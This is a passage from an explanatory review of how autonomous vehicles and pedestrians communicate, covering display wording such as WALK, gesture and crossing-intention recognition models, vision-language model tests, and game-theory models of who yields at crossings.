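A car that displays WALK implies that the pedestrian can get across, which depends on traffic in other lanes as well as the car's own behaviour. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) tested this in virtual reality on multi-lane streets. The cars in each of two lanes had no display, a status message or a command, and the researchers recorded when a display misled pedestrians.

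When the cars in lane 2 had no display, a command on the cars in lane 1 misled significantly more people than a status message did. When the cars in lane 1 had displays, a command on the cars in lane 2 again misled significantly more people. Older participants were more likely to be misled, and men less likely. The misleading effect of commands is the strongest evidence against them among these studies, because it concerns what people did and because the danger arises from people following commands, which is also what made WALK look good in the surveys.

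The pedestrian also bears the risk if the car stops yielding. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' scenarios, the car lost track of people who had started to cross on green. Two participants said afterwards that they did not know how long the car would wait, and one of them was unsure whether there was time to get back to safety. A driver who has waved somebody across can see that they are still in the road, but these participants had no way to tell whether the car could still detect them.

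A status message can express uncertainty, but a command hardly can, because pedestrians would not know how to act on a "WALK" message with 20% confidence. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) examined vehicles that displayed their confidence in what they had detected, for example "Pedestrian Detected" with a percentage. Participants trusted the vehicle more when it displayed high confidence. In interviews, 12 people said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. One person liked the text but began to question the vehicle's actions when they saw a figure such as 20%.

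The same problem creates a liability risk. If a car displays WALK and a second car hits the pedestrian, the first car's manufacturer has to explain why its car told the pedestrian to walk into traffic. If the car had displayed BRAKING, the manufacturer would only have to show that it was braking. Eisma and colleagues suggest SAFE TO CROSS as an alternative, provided that the vehicle's sensors cover every direction and can establish with confidence that crossing is safe. SAFE TO CROSS sounds gentler than WALK but is a stronger assurance, because it explicitly covers the whole road.

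These practical objections explain why most reviewers still recommend status messages. Tran and colleagues report that reviews broadly agree on this, even though pedestrians in some experiments prefer instructions. Eisma and colleagues say that WALK, the message that did best in their own study, should perhaps not appear on vehicles, especially if further research shows that people obey it blindly.

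Bazilinskyy and colleagues add a technical reason. A car can display BRAKING without knowing anything about pedestrians, but it has to recognise them before it can sensibly display WALK. This argument is much weaker for a vehicle with two-way communication, which has to recognise the pedestrian anyway. The problems of other lanes and other people at the kerb remain.

### Commands, or commands that take no reply?

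The remaining complaint is that nothing the pedestrian does makes any difference. Colley, Belz and Rukzio (2021) likewise point out in *Investigating the Effects of Feedback Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* that the vehicles' messages go only one way.

A man waiting for a friend at a crossing might see a car stop and display WALK. He doesn't want to cross, so he waves it on, but the panel still reads WALK. The word was harmless at first, but it becomes irritating once he has declined. If the panel read WAITING instead, the car would still be ignoring him, but it wouldn't be telling him to do something he had just refused to do.

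The example suggests that commands and missing replies each annoy people somewhat, and that the two together annoy them more. Existing studies cannot confirm this because hardly any have varied both. The table compares what the relevant studies varied.

| Study | Did the wording change? | Could the pedestrian affect the message? |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | No | Only by being detected |
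| Bazilinskyy and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Eisma and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Epke and colleagues | No, always "I SEE YOU" | Yes, by raising a hand in one condition |
| *Improving Pedestrian Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* | Yes | Yes, by seeming unsure |

The trust study comes closest. In some cases, the vehicle adapted its communication when a pedestrian seemed unsure whether to cross, and this significantly increased trust. That fits the idea that people want a vehicle to respond to them, whatever style it uses. But hesitating is different from asking for something, and the study measured trust, so it doesn't show whether people resented the commands or whether adapting them reduced any resentment.

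Nguyen and colleagues' interviews slightly support the same explanation, since more participants remarked on the lack of a response than on being commanded. But the numbers were small and the sensors often weren't working, so this result justifies little more than running a better experiment.

Such an experiment would need two wordings, WALK and WILL STOP, and two kinds of car. One car would display its message only after the participant raised a hand. The other would display the same message at the time it had appeared for an earlier participant, regardless of what the new participant did. Both would brake identically. Participants would then say how clear the message was and, separately, whether they minded it. If they disliked WALK as much after asking to cross as when it appeared unprompted, they would be objecting to the command itself. If the dislike mostly disappeared when they had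 asked, they would be objecting mainly to the lack of a reply.

The second result would make sense, because WALK becomes permission once a person has asked to cross. The experiment would also have to include refusals, such as a car that answers a raised hand with DON'T WALK. Refusals would be a harder test, because few people are likely to mind a command that gives them what they asked for.

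## How can a vehicle recognise a step forward or a hand gesture?

A car can answer a raised hand only if its software finds the hand in a camera image and works out what it means. Most systems do this in steps, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Detect the people in the image and draw a box around each one.
2. Track each person from frame to frame, so that the software can tell that the figure now at the kerb is the one who was walking a second ago.
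3. Locate the person's joints, which researchers call pose estimation.
4. Measure how the joints, or the box as a whole, move over time.
5. Predict whether the person will cross, or classify the gesture.
6. Infer the addressee, since the person may be signalling to somebody else.
7. Attach a confidence to the answer, so that the vehicle can treat a doubtful wave differently from a clear one.

Every stage of recognition gets harder with distance because the pedestrian takes up fewer pixels. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, an adult 40 m away is about 70 pixels tall, with a hand 7 or 8 pixels long and a head about 10 pixels high. The small head is a problem because, according to *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026), a close crop of the head is a better guide than the whole body to whether a pedestrian is looking.

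Detecting a pedestrian early also does not help if the later steps fail. A self-driving test car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 detected them 5.6 seconds before impact, but did not recognise that a crash was coming until 1.2 seconds before impact. Vinkestijn and You (2026) use this case in *GLANCE-LT* to argue that vehicles should predict crossings earlier.

### Predicting a step into the road

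Crossing-intention models take a short stretch of video and estimate the probability that a pedestrian will cross. Early models fed hand-designed measurements, such as joint positions and heading, into simple statistical classifiers. According to *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), these were prone to errors when something hid part of the body and generalised poorly to new places. Newer models are mostly neural networks that learn from labelled video.

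Researchers usually test models that predict pedestrian crossing on two sets of dashcam footage. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) consists of the 346 clips from Rasouli and colleagues' windscreen study. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has more than six hours of driving in downtown Toronto, all in clear weather, with 1,842 labelled pedestrians and a record of the car's speed. In the standard test, a model gets 16 frames (0.53 seconds) of video and must predict whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later.

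*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a model that does this without locating any joints. One part extrapolates the car's speed and the position of the box around the pedestrian over the next two seconds. Another part processes camera images with the past and predicted boxes drawn on them, which relates the person's path to the road. The model also reduces the scene to a small diagram, with lines from the pedestrian at the centre to the road, the pavement, the two largest vehicles and the two largest other pedestrians. It records the length and angle of each line, then combines all this information into a yes or no answer.

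The table compares it with other recent models. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted crossings that happened) with recall (the share of actual crossings that the model predicted). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model scores highly only if both are high.

| Model | Accuracy on PIE | F1 on PIE | Accuracy on JAAD | F1 on JAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSOP-Net (2025) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
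| GTransPDM (2025) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| TrajFusionNet (2026) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| TrajFusionNet+ (2026) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

*MTF-Net* (2026) reports a higher F1 on PIE, 0.90, and an accuracy of 0.93. Its estimated probability of crossing rises over several frames as the pedestrian changes posture, turns their head or begins a step.

The accuracy figures overstate how well the models predict crossings, because most pedestrians in the footage don't cross. One older model in Landry and Akhloufi's tests predicted a crossing for everybody in JAAD and was right 20% of the time. A model that predicted no crossings would have scored 80%, which makes 89% less impressive. TrajFusionNet+ had a precision of 0.65 on JAAD, so about a third of the crossings it predicted did not happen.

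The scores also depend on training a separate model for each dataset, whereas a vehicle has to use the same software everywhere. When Landry and Akhloufi trained one model on both datasets, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.77 on PIE and from 0.73 to 0.65 on JAAD. Part of the drop came from leaving out the car's speed, which JAAD does not record as a number. The footage also differs, and *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) contrasts the continuous driving in PIE with JAAD's focus on intersections.

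TrajFusionNet+ took 0.2 seconds to produce an answer on a consumer graphics card, not counting detection and tracking. It also needs 0.53 seconds of video, so the total is about 0.73 seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h travels 6 m. To brake comfortably, the car must start within 23 m, so it would cover about a quarter of that distance before the model produced an answer. A lighter version took 0.09 seconds, and its F1 score on PIE was only 0.01 lower.

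### Predicting further ahead

One to two seconds of warning gives the car little time to brake. Suppose a pedestrian is going to step out just as the car, travelling at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), would reach them. If the car has t seconds of warning and brakes at once, it needs a deceleration of 8.3 ÷ (2t) m/s² to stop in time. That is about 2 m/s² with two seconds of warning, which is roughly the limit for comfort, and more than 4 m/s² with one second, which would throw passengers forward.

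Vinkestijn and You therefore tested predictions up to four seconds ahead. They arranged eight frames in a grid, with a red box around the pedestrian in each, and gave the grid to a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in words. The prompt included the car's speed and listed seven things to check, including the pedestrian's head, the traffic light and whether other people were crossing. The researchers had trained the model further on PIE, and they combined its answer with one from TrEP, an existing model that uses only the pedestrian's box and the car's speed.

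The table shows the combination's results. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Warning | Braking needed at 30 km/h | F1 on PIE | F1 on PIE, TrEP alone | AUC on JAAD, without training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1.0 m/s² | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 3 s | 1.4 m/s² | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
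| 2 s | 2.1 m/s² | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 1 s | 4.2 m/s² | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The last column is the most relevant to a vehicle in a new city, and its results are poor. The vision-language model did slightly better on JAAD without TrEP at four seconds, with an AUC of 0.63, but JAAD has only 59 usable samples at that interval. The F1 scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose each model's cut-off between yes and no using half of the test data, then scored it on the other half.

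Their analysis of what people do before crossing is more encouraging. Four seconds beforehand, 73% of the people who went on to cross had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who did not. Only 38% of those who crossed were moving towards the road at that point, against 30% of those who did not, and the difference became clear only in the last two seconds. A system that waits for a step forward will therefore usually get less than two seconds of warning, while one that detects a turned head can get four.

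### The car's own speed

The vision-language model's most useful cue was the car's speed rather than anything the pedestrian did. When Vinkestijn and You told it to check only speed, its F1 was higher at every horizon than with all seven cues, for example 0.56 against 0.55 at four seconds and 0.70 against 0.63 at two. When they removed speed from the full list, F1 at four seconds fell to 0.38, whereas leaving out the pedestrian's head and gaze made no difference at that horizon, probably because other cues carried much of the same information.

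This is a concern for using such a model in an autonomous vehicle. Human drivers recorded both datasets, and a driver who had noticed somebody about to cross may already have been slowing down. The car's speed would then reflect the driver's judgement. An autonomous vehicle's speed depends instead on what its own software has already decided. If the software had not detected the pedestrian, the vehicle would not be slowing, and its steady speed would lead the model to predict that nobody was about to cross.

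TrajFusionNet+ relies less on speed. Without speed as an input, its F1 on PIE fell from 0.87 to 0.81 and its recall from 0.88 to 0.76. A fairer test for autonomous driving would leave speed out or use footage in which the car kept a constant speed until the prediction.

### Wanting to cross

Predicting a crossing is also different from recognising a request. The tests classify people as crossers or non-crossers by what they did, so a person who wanted to cross but stayed on the kerb because the driver kept going counts as a non-crosser, like somebody waiting for a bus.

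In one of Vinkestijn and You's examples from PIE, a pedestrian waits at a crosswalk and turns their head to the road. All the older models predicted, four seconds ahead, that the person would cross. The new model correctly predicted that they would not. But the person may have been waiting for the car to stop. If so, a vehicle that drove on because of the prediction would itself keep them from crossing.

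Standing still has the same problem. Four seconds before the event, 64% of non-crossers were standing still, compared with 34% of crossers, so a model trained on this data will tend to associate waiting with not crossing. A polite pedestrian who stays on the kerb until a car gives way can look like somebody who doesn't want to cross. Crossing-intention models are therefore better suited to avoiding a collision than to deciding whether somebody is asking for something, which a hand gesture can make clear if the vehicle recognises it.

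### Classifying a gesture from 17 points

Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a gesture classifier simple enough to follow from start to finish. They chose 180 clips from Brand and Schmitz's video collection, all filmed outdoors from the front: 53 of "stop", 28 of "go", 48 of "thank and greet" and 51 with no gesture.

Pose-estimation software first finds 17 points on the body in every frame: the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. These positions are in pixels, so they depend on where the person is in the image and how far away they are. To remove both effects, the researchers measure everything from the midpoint of the hips and divide by the size of the torso. They define torso size s as the average of four distances between the shoulders and the hips:

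s = [d(LS, LH) + d(LS, RH) + d(RS, LH) + d(RS, RH)] ÷ 4

Here d is the distance in pixels, LS and RS are the left and right shoulders, and LH and RH are the left and right hips. Each point p then becomes (p − c) ÷ s, where c is the midpoint of the hips. If a wrist is 90 pixels above the hips and the torso measures 60 pixels, the wrist is 1.5 torso lengths above them. At half the distance, the measurements double to 180 and 120 pixels, but the result is still 1.5. The researchers chose the torso because its size hardly changes during a gesture, whereas a person's height in the image changes when they raise an arm or bend.

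The next step reduces each clip to 76 numbers. Seventy-one are static features, which describe where the body was: the average and maximum horizontal and vertical position of each of the 17 points, plus the average distance from each wrist to its shoulder and between the two wrists. The other five are dynamic features, which describe how the hands moved: the average speed and acceleration of each wrist, and the ratio of the two speeds.

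A random forest then assigns the class. It combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the right wrist was above a certain height. The table shows the results with each set of features.

| Features | How many | Accuracy | "Stop" clips classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static only | 71 | 83.3% | 59% |
| Dynamic only | 5 | 66.7% | Not stated |
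| Both | 76 | 87.0% | 71% |

Position alone did much better than movement alone, but the comparison is uneven because there were 71 static features and only five dynamic ones. The dynamic features also leave out most of what makes a movement recognisable. Average speed does not include direction or rhythm, so an arm swinging from side to side and a hand patting the air can produce the same number. Mahdi and colleagues suggest adding the movement's frequency and duration, or using a model that processes the frames in order.

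The results also come from few clips. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 54 clips, 17 of which showed "stop". If that is right, adding movement raised the number of correct answers from 45 to 47, and both extra correct answers could have been for "stop" clips. With 47 out of 54 correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 76% and 94%.

### Why "stop" looks like "thank you"

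A pedestrian asking a car to stop and one thanking the driver may both raise a hand to about the same height with the palm forward. Static features can hardly separate the two gestures, so the classifier got only 59% of the "stop" clips right when it had no movement features. Movement helps because people tend to hold a hand still for "stop" and wave it for "thank you". But the "stop" class also included a "slow down" gesture, in which the arm moves up and down, and Mahdi and colleagues think repeated movements like this caused many of the remaining errors.

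The 17 points end at the wrist, which makes the problem worse. A thumbs-up, which belongs to the "thank and greet" class, has the same wrist position as a fist or an open palm. Software that also locates the fingers could tell these gestures apart at close range, but probably not when the hand is 7 pixels long.

Mistaking a "stop" gesture for "thank you" is more dangerous than the reverse, because the vehicle may drive on as if the pedestrian were satisfied. The reverse mistake makes it brake for no reason.

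The most informative single feature was the speed of the left hand because, according to the paper, pedestrians on the right side of the road mainly signal with that hand. Pedestrians on the left side would presumably use their right hand, so a vehicle would need training clips from both sides, or mirrored copies of the existing ones.

### Clips that start and end with the gesture

The 87% applies to videos that people had already edited. The researchers cropped each clip to one pedestrian, removing the surroundings, and for the three gesture classes they also cut the frames before and after the gesture. A vehicle receives continuous video of a street, so it has to detect that a gesture has begun before it can classify the gesture.

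Trimming also hides a delay. The classifier averages positions and speeds over the whole gesture, so it cannot classify the gesture until it ends. If a wave lasts one second, a car at 30 km/h travels 8 m before classification starts. A working system would have to classify the gesture from the first part of the movement, when a rising hand could be about to wave or to scratch an ear.

The choice of classes also made the task easier. Mahdi and colleagues left out categories they considered ambiguous or dependent on context, such as "Don't Understand". None of their four classes covers hailing a taxi, so a driverless taxi using this classifier would have to assign a hail to one of those four.

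Better training data would help, but little exists. *GLADAS* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated pedestrian gestures, noted that most research concerned messages from cars to pedestrians and little concerned the reverse. The table lists the main collections that later studies have used or considered.

| Dataset | What it contains | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| GLADAS | Simulated gestures seen from the front | No real people |
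| Traffic Control Gesture | 250 sequences of 3D skeletons | Traffic police only, and no video |
| Brand and Schmitz's videos | More than 1,000 videos, in virtual reality and outdoors | Only 180 suited the Leeds classifier |
| Acted Traffic Gestures | 8 short videos | One actor, indoors |
| Instructive Traffic Gestures In-the-Wild | 18 videos of police directing traffic at a bike race | No labels |
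| JAAD | 346 clips of ordinary driving | Only 23 contain a gesture to the car |

### Vision-language models in 2025

A vision-language model might overcome the shortage of data because its general training includes many pictures of people. It can also use the street scene as well as the pedestrian's pose. Bossen and colleagues tested three such models, none specially trained on traffic gestures, on the eight acted videos in the table. The actor stood one to two metres from the camera in front of a white wall. The models had to assign each eight-frame segment, about a quarter of a second long, to one of nine classes.

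| Who described the gesture | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Two of the models hardly distinguished between gestures. Qwen2 labelled 56 of the 62 stretches "stop" and the other six "hail", while VideoLLaMA2 labelled 53 stretches "hail". VideoLLaMA3 did well on "stop" and "hail" but confused "reverse" with "stop", which also involves palms facing the car.

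The experts' score shows how hard a quarter of a second is to interpret, even for licensed drivers who, unlike the models, knew the whole video and its title. The test used only models that could run on a computer in the car without an internet connection. That restriction is sensible for a vehicle, but it excluded the strongest models of the time. The test covered only three models, one actor and eight videos, so the scores are weak evidence about other models or conditions.

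Bossen and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions with a reference description of each gesture. The models' average similarity scores were 0.44 to 0.50, close to the experts' 0.54. But the same models classified the gestures poorly, so similar wording did not mean that they had interpreted the gestures correctly. The classification scores are more useful because a vehicle needs to know the gesture's class, or at least the right action to take.

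Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, studied the errors of a stronger model, GPT-4o, in videos of real streets. They found explicit gestures to the car in only 23 of JAAD's 346 videos. They added 23 videos in which pedestrians looked at the car without gesturing, and 23 in which they neither looked nor gestured. For each video, the model answered 0 for no gesture to the vehicle, 1 for a clear gesture or 0.5 if it was uncertain. They used three versions of the prompt and took the majority answer.

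GPT-4o gave a wrong or uncertain answer for 21 of the 23 videos with gestures. In 16 of those, the gesture was small, quick or easy to overlook. People raised a hand only to the waist or chest, where it blended with their clothes, or gestured while holding a shopping bag. Some only nodded. One nod was so slight that the researcher could not find it after watching the video several times, although the dataset listed it. The gestures in the other five videos were clearer and included hands raised above the shoulder.

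The model's answers were also wrong or, more often, uncertain for 26 of the 46 videos without gestures. In four of these videos, people were doing something else with their hands, such as holding a phone or adjusting a hat. In 12, they were near the road and looking at the car, and in 10 they were already crossing while the car was some way off. The model's explanations often cited a person facing the vehicle or being close to it as a sign of interaction.

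Those explanations are only suggestive, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. The number of frames may also have affected the comparison, because GPT-4o was given 50 from each video with a gesture and 10 from each of the others. But the researchers watched the videos themselves and reached the same conclusion about small gestures, so that part of the finding is convincing.

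### What newer tests add

*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. GPT-4o named the gesture correctly in 98.4% of cases but chose the right response in only 53.3%. The test paired still photographs of six hand gestures with written descriptions of the setting, such as a marked crosswalk with one vehicle stopped at the line. The model then had to choose between stopping at once, paying attention, getting help, doing nothing and checking further.

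The two studies are consistent if recognition depends heavily on the image. A system that easily names a posed hand in a photograph can easily miss a half-raised hand in a few frames of dashcam video. After recognising a gesture, the system still has to work out what it means in that setting. When Kim and colleagues replaced the photograph with the name and shape of the gesture, GPT-4o's score rose only to 56.2%. A table that gave the most common correct response for each gesture would have scored 62.5%.

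However, the correct responses were partly a matter of opinion. The researchers and their colleagues chose them for 48 combinations of gesture and setting, and did not measure how often other people would agree. For instance, they decided that an open palm at the crosswalk called for attention but not an immediate stop. They acknowledge that a photograph cannot rule out that the stopped vehicle is about to pull away.

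GPT-4o and the other four models in that test were no longer new in 2026. *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild* (Hegde, Prajwal and Zisserman, 2026) tested a more recent model, Gemini 3.5, on distinguishing gestures that illustrated a word from the other hand movements people make while talking. Gemini 3.5 was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a smaller model trained for the task reached 75.8%. Speakers in lectures and interviews are not pedestrians, but the task resembles telling a wave from a hand that happens to move.

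The specialist model did better when it had ten seconds of video around a four-second clip, because it could compare a gesture with the person's usual movements. But a vehicle approaching at 30 km/h from 40 m away would reach the person in under five seconds.

*OmniTraffic* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about traffic scenes, but not about gestures. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, answered 72.4% correctly, compared with 92.9% for people. In February 2026, *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) still judged vision-language models too unreliable to interpret traffic gestures from video alone, but it based this on the 2025 test of acted gestures. The low scores from that test are a poor guide to what the newest models could do, and nobody seems to have published a test of 2026 models on pedestrians' gestures to vehicles.

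### Working out the addressee

Correctly classifying a "stop" gesture does not help a vehicle if the pedestrian was signalling to a taxi behind it. Most of the tests leave this problem out. The Leeds clips show one person facing the camera, and Bossen and colleagues scored only the part of a gesture meant for the vehicle carrying the camera, even though two of their videos combined a "stop" for that vehicle with an instruction for others.

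The obvious cue to which car a pedestrian is addressing is the direction the person is facing, but the system has to measure it precisely. Two cars 20 m away in neighbouring lanes 3.5 m apart are separated by about 10° as seen by the pedestrian. At 40 m the difference is 5°, which a system would struggle to measure from an image of a head 10 pixels high. A car following directly behind another is in almost the same direction.

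Timing and position can help show which car a gesture is meant for. A palm raised just as one car starts to move is probably meant for that car, and a wave from somebody walking away from the road is probably not meant for any car. A headset could measure the direction of the pedestrian's hand more exactly, but few pedestrians wear one.

### How sure the vehicle should be

Every classifier can attach a score to its answer. Vinkestijn and You, for example, compute their model's score from the probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no", as P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)]. A score of 0.8 means that the pedestrian will cross in eight cases out of ten only if someone has calibrated the scores by checking them against what happened and correcting them.

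A system that accepts only high-scoring answers is more reliable but misses more gestures. When Hegde and colleagues accepted only answers with a score of at least 0.9, their specialist model was right about 93% of the time but found only 35% of the meaningful gestures. Some models also rarely indicate uncertainty. In Kim and colleagues' test, "check further" was the correct response for 1,200 of the 4,800 items. GPT-4o chose it 1,276 times, though often for the wrong items, another model chose it 16 times, and the other three never did.

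Because gestures are rare, a detector with a good accuracy score can still be wrong most of the times it reports one. Dey and Terken's study found explicit communication in 2.7% of crossings. At that rate, 270 of 10,000 crossings would include a gesture. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector catches 90% of gestures and wrongly reports a gesture in 5% of crossings without one. It would catch 243 gestures and raise about 487 false alarms, so only about one in three of its detections would be real.

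Gaze, position and context could improve on this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the system checks three more things before accepting a detection:

| Check | Real gestures that pass | False alarms that pass | Real gestures left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | – | – | 243 | 487 | 33% |
| Person is facing the car | 90% | 45% | 219 | 219 | 50% |
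| Person is at the kerb or in the road | 80% | 20% | 175 | 44 | 80% |
| Car and person are both waiting | 60% | 15% | 105 | 7 | 94% |

After all three checks, nearly every remaining detection is a real gesture, but the system has also discarded more than half of the real gestures it first detected. It would work better if each check raised or lowered its confidence, so that a very clear wave could still count after failing one check.

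The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the three checks as independent. People at the kerb are more likely to be facing the car, so the second check partly repeats the first. Gaze may also add less than the table suggests because people often look at traffic without gesturing. In the windscreen study, 92% of pedestrians whose intentions were clear looked at the traffic, nearly all of them without gesturing. If people are as likely to be looking at the car during a false alarm as during a real gesture, checking their gaze achieves nothing. It may even do harm, as it seems to have done with GPT-4o.

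The false-alarm rate also has to apply to the whole encounter. A system that checks for a gesture once a second makes ten checks on somebody who waits for ten seconds. If each check has only a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 10%.

Context has the strongest effect because it changes how common gestures are. Epke and colleagues recorded a gesture rate of 70% when a gesture could make their virtual car yield. At that rate, about 98% of the same detector's detections would be correct without any extra checks. If pedestrians learned that cars respond to gestures and began to use them more, detections would become more reliable even if the software stayed the same.

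## When should a vehicle do what a pedestrian asks?

After recognising a raised hand, a vehicle still has to decide whether to stop. The pedestrian and the people in the car both want to go first, and game theory's standard model for this kind of contest is the game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

Suppose a pedestrian and a vehicle meet at a crossing, and each gets a payoff of 1 for going first, 0 for waiting and −C for a collision. In the table, the pedestrian's payoff comes first.

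| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, 0 | −C, −C |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Let q be the probability that the car fails to yield, and assume that failing to yield to somebody who has stepped out always means a collision. Stepping out is then worth (1 − q) − qC on average. Waiting is worth 0, so stepping out pays when

q < 1 ÷ (1 + C)

Soni and Fox (2026) suggest in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that people would value avoiding a real collision at something like millions of seconds of their time. If the figure is five million and going first saves five seconds, C is one million. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the car fails to yield less than about one time in a million. Few people would trust a human driver to yield that reliably. But if a vehicle always yields, q is zero, and stepping out is worthwhile however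 large C is.

### Pedestrian supremacy

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, uses the game of chicken to predict that pedestrians would dominate city streets. Today they usually give way to cars even where they have priority, because they have more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. Once they know that a car has no human driver and will obey the law, they can cross when they like. They may only need to step into the street to make it slow down.

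In a thought experiment, Millard-Ball imagines a 2050 in which Manhattan is gridlocked and children play basketball on residential streets. Planners could remove crosswalks, fence off the pavement and punish jaywalkers, or they could accept the change and keep cars at the edges of busy districts. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, Millard-Ball had wanted to step in front of an autonomous vehicle but always noticed one "a bit too late".

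Millard-Ball adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to brake. If its software takes half a second to react, a car travelling at 30 km/h covers 4 m before it starts braking and another 5 m while braking hard at 7 m/s². A pedestrian who steps out less than 9 m ahead will be hit, however cautiously the car is programmed.

### Playing chicken one step at a time

In the simple game, each side makes one choice. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, developed a version called sequential chicken, in which both sides keep choosing as they approach. It makes several assumptions:

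- The pedestrian and the vehicle move in straight lines towards the same point, along paths divided into squares.
- On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to advance one square or two.
- Neither can steer, stop completely or communicate except through its position.
- Both lose the same amount from a collision, and the same amount from each turn of delay, and both know this.

The researchers solve the game backwards from the collision point. If the vehicle is y squares away and the pedestrian is x squares away, their next choices lead to one of four positions:

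| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle slow | (y − 1, x − 1) | (y − 1, x − 2) |
| Vehicle fast | (y − 2, x − 1) | (y − 2, x − 2) |

The later stages of the game give each position a value, so each turn is a small game of chicken with known payoffs. When the two players are level, the best strategy is to slow down with a probability that rises towards one half as they get closer. If only one slows, the other goes first.

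The probability of having yielded never reaches 1, so a small chance remains that neither side yields. Fox and colleagues conclude that if position is the only signal, the best strategies must include some chance of a collision. Without that chance, pedestrians could take priority every time and the vehicle would make no progress, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The researchers suggest that other forms of signalling might make a collision less likely. Gestures and replies are obvious candidates, but the model does not include them.

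Equal stakes are also unrealistic, because a pedestrian has far more to lose than a car. Camara and Fox (2022) report in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* that when the stakes are unequal, the weaker side yields more often. The one-shot game can give the opposite result. In its mixed equilibrium, where both sides choose at random, the car keeps going with probability 1 ÷ (1 + C), where C is how much the pedestrian has to lose, so the car keeps going less often as C rises. Because the result can reverse with the set-up of the game, it is a weak basis for programming a car.

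### Testing the model on people

Researchers have used experiments to estimate how much time people would give up to avoid a crash.

| Experiment | Participants | Value placed on avoiding a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Board game | 16, in pairs | Less than saving time |
| Two people walking towards a crossing point | Pairs | About 3 seconds |
| Virtual reality | 11, 9 and 6 in three experiments | Far more than saving time |
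| Real autonomous vehicle | 27 | About 3 seconds |

The first result is better evidence about board games than about traffic. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), the pairs played first normally and then for chocolate. Whoever crossed first got two pieces and the other player got one, but neither got any if they crashed. The pairs crashed more often when playing for chocolate.

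For the real-vehicle test, Soni and Fox used a one-seat vehicle limited to 0.2 m/s, or 0.7 km/h. Participants had to take small steps to slow their walking similarly. Each made 20 crossings while the vehicle used sequential chicken to choose between full and half speed. The researchers recorded 572 moments when the two were on course to collide, and the pedestrian went first after 57% of them. The probability that a pedestrian had yielded rose from about zero at 4 m to almost one near the collision point, much as the model predicts.

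The estimate of three seconds is too low for real traffic because the vehicle moved very slowly and participants knew that a safety passenger could stop it. The passenger made three emergency stops, and all the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. These stops are the closest any of these experiments came to testing Millard-Ball's argument. They support its mechanism, but they occurred in only three of about 540 crossings.

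### Blocking and teasing

Some people have also exploited cautious vehicles on public streets. Automated minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, had software that stopped them whenever anyone stepped in front. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) report in *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* that some pedestrians seemed to learn this within a few days and began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours. Some did it for fun, delaying commuters.

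For *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues analysed 22 hours of video from the two towns. If the rate of once every three hours comes from that footage, it represents about seven incidents. That is enough to show that people will do it, but far from the constant interruptions Millard-Ball imagined.

Incidents in 2026 were more hostile. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a report that a man had been trapping Waymo's driverless taxis, then throwing cartons of eggs at them. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger in San Francisco who was left helpless while vandals attacked the taxi.

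The game of chicken doesn't explain these attacks, because the attackers were not trying to save a few seconds crossing a road. They did rely on the same weakness, since a taxi that won't drive into a person is easy to trap. News reports are also a poor guide to how often this happens, because reporters rarely cover pedestrians who let a taxi pass.

### Why most people don't push in

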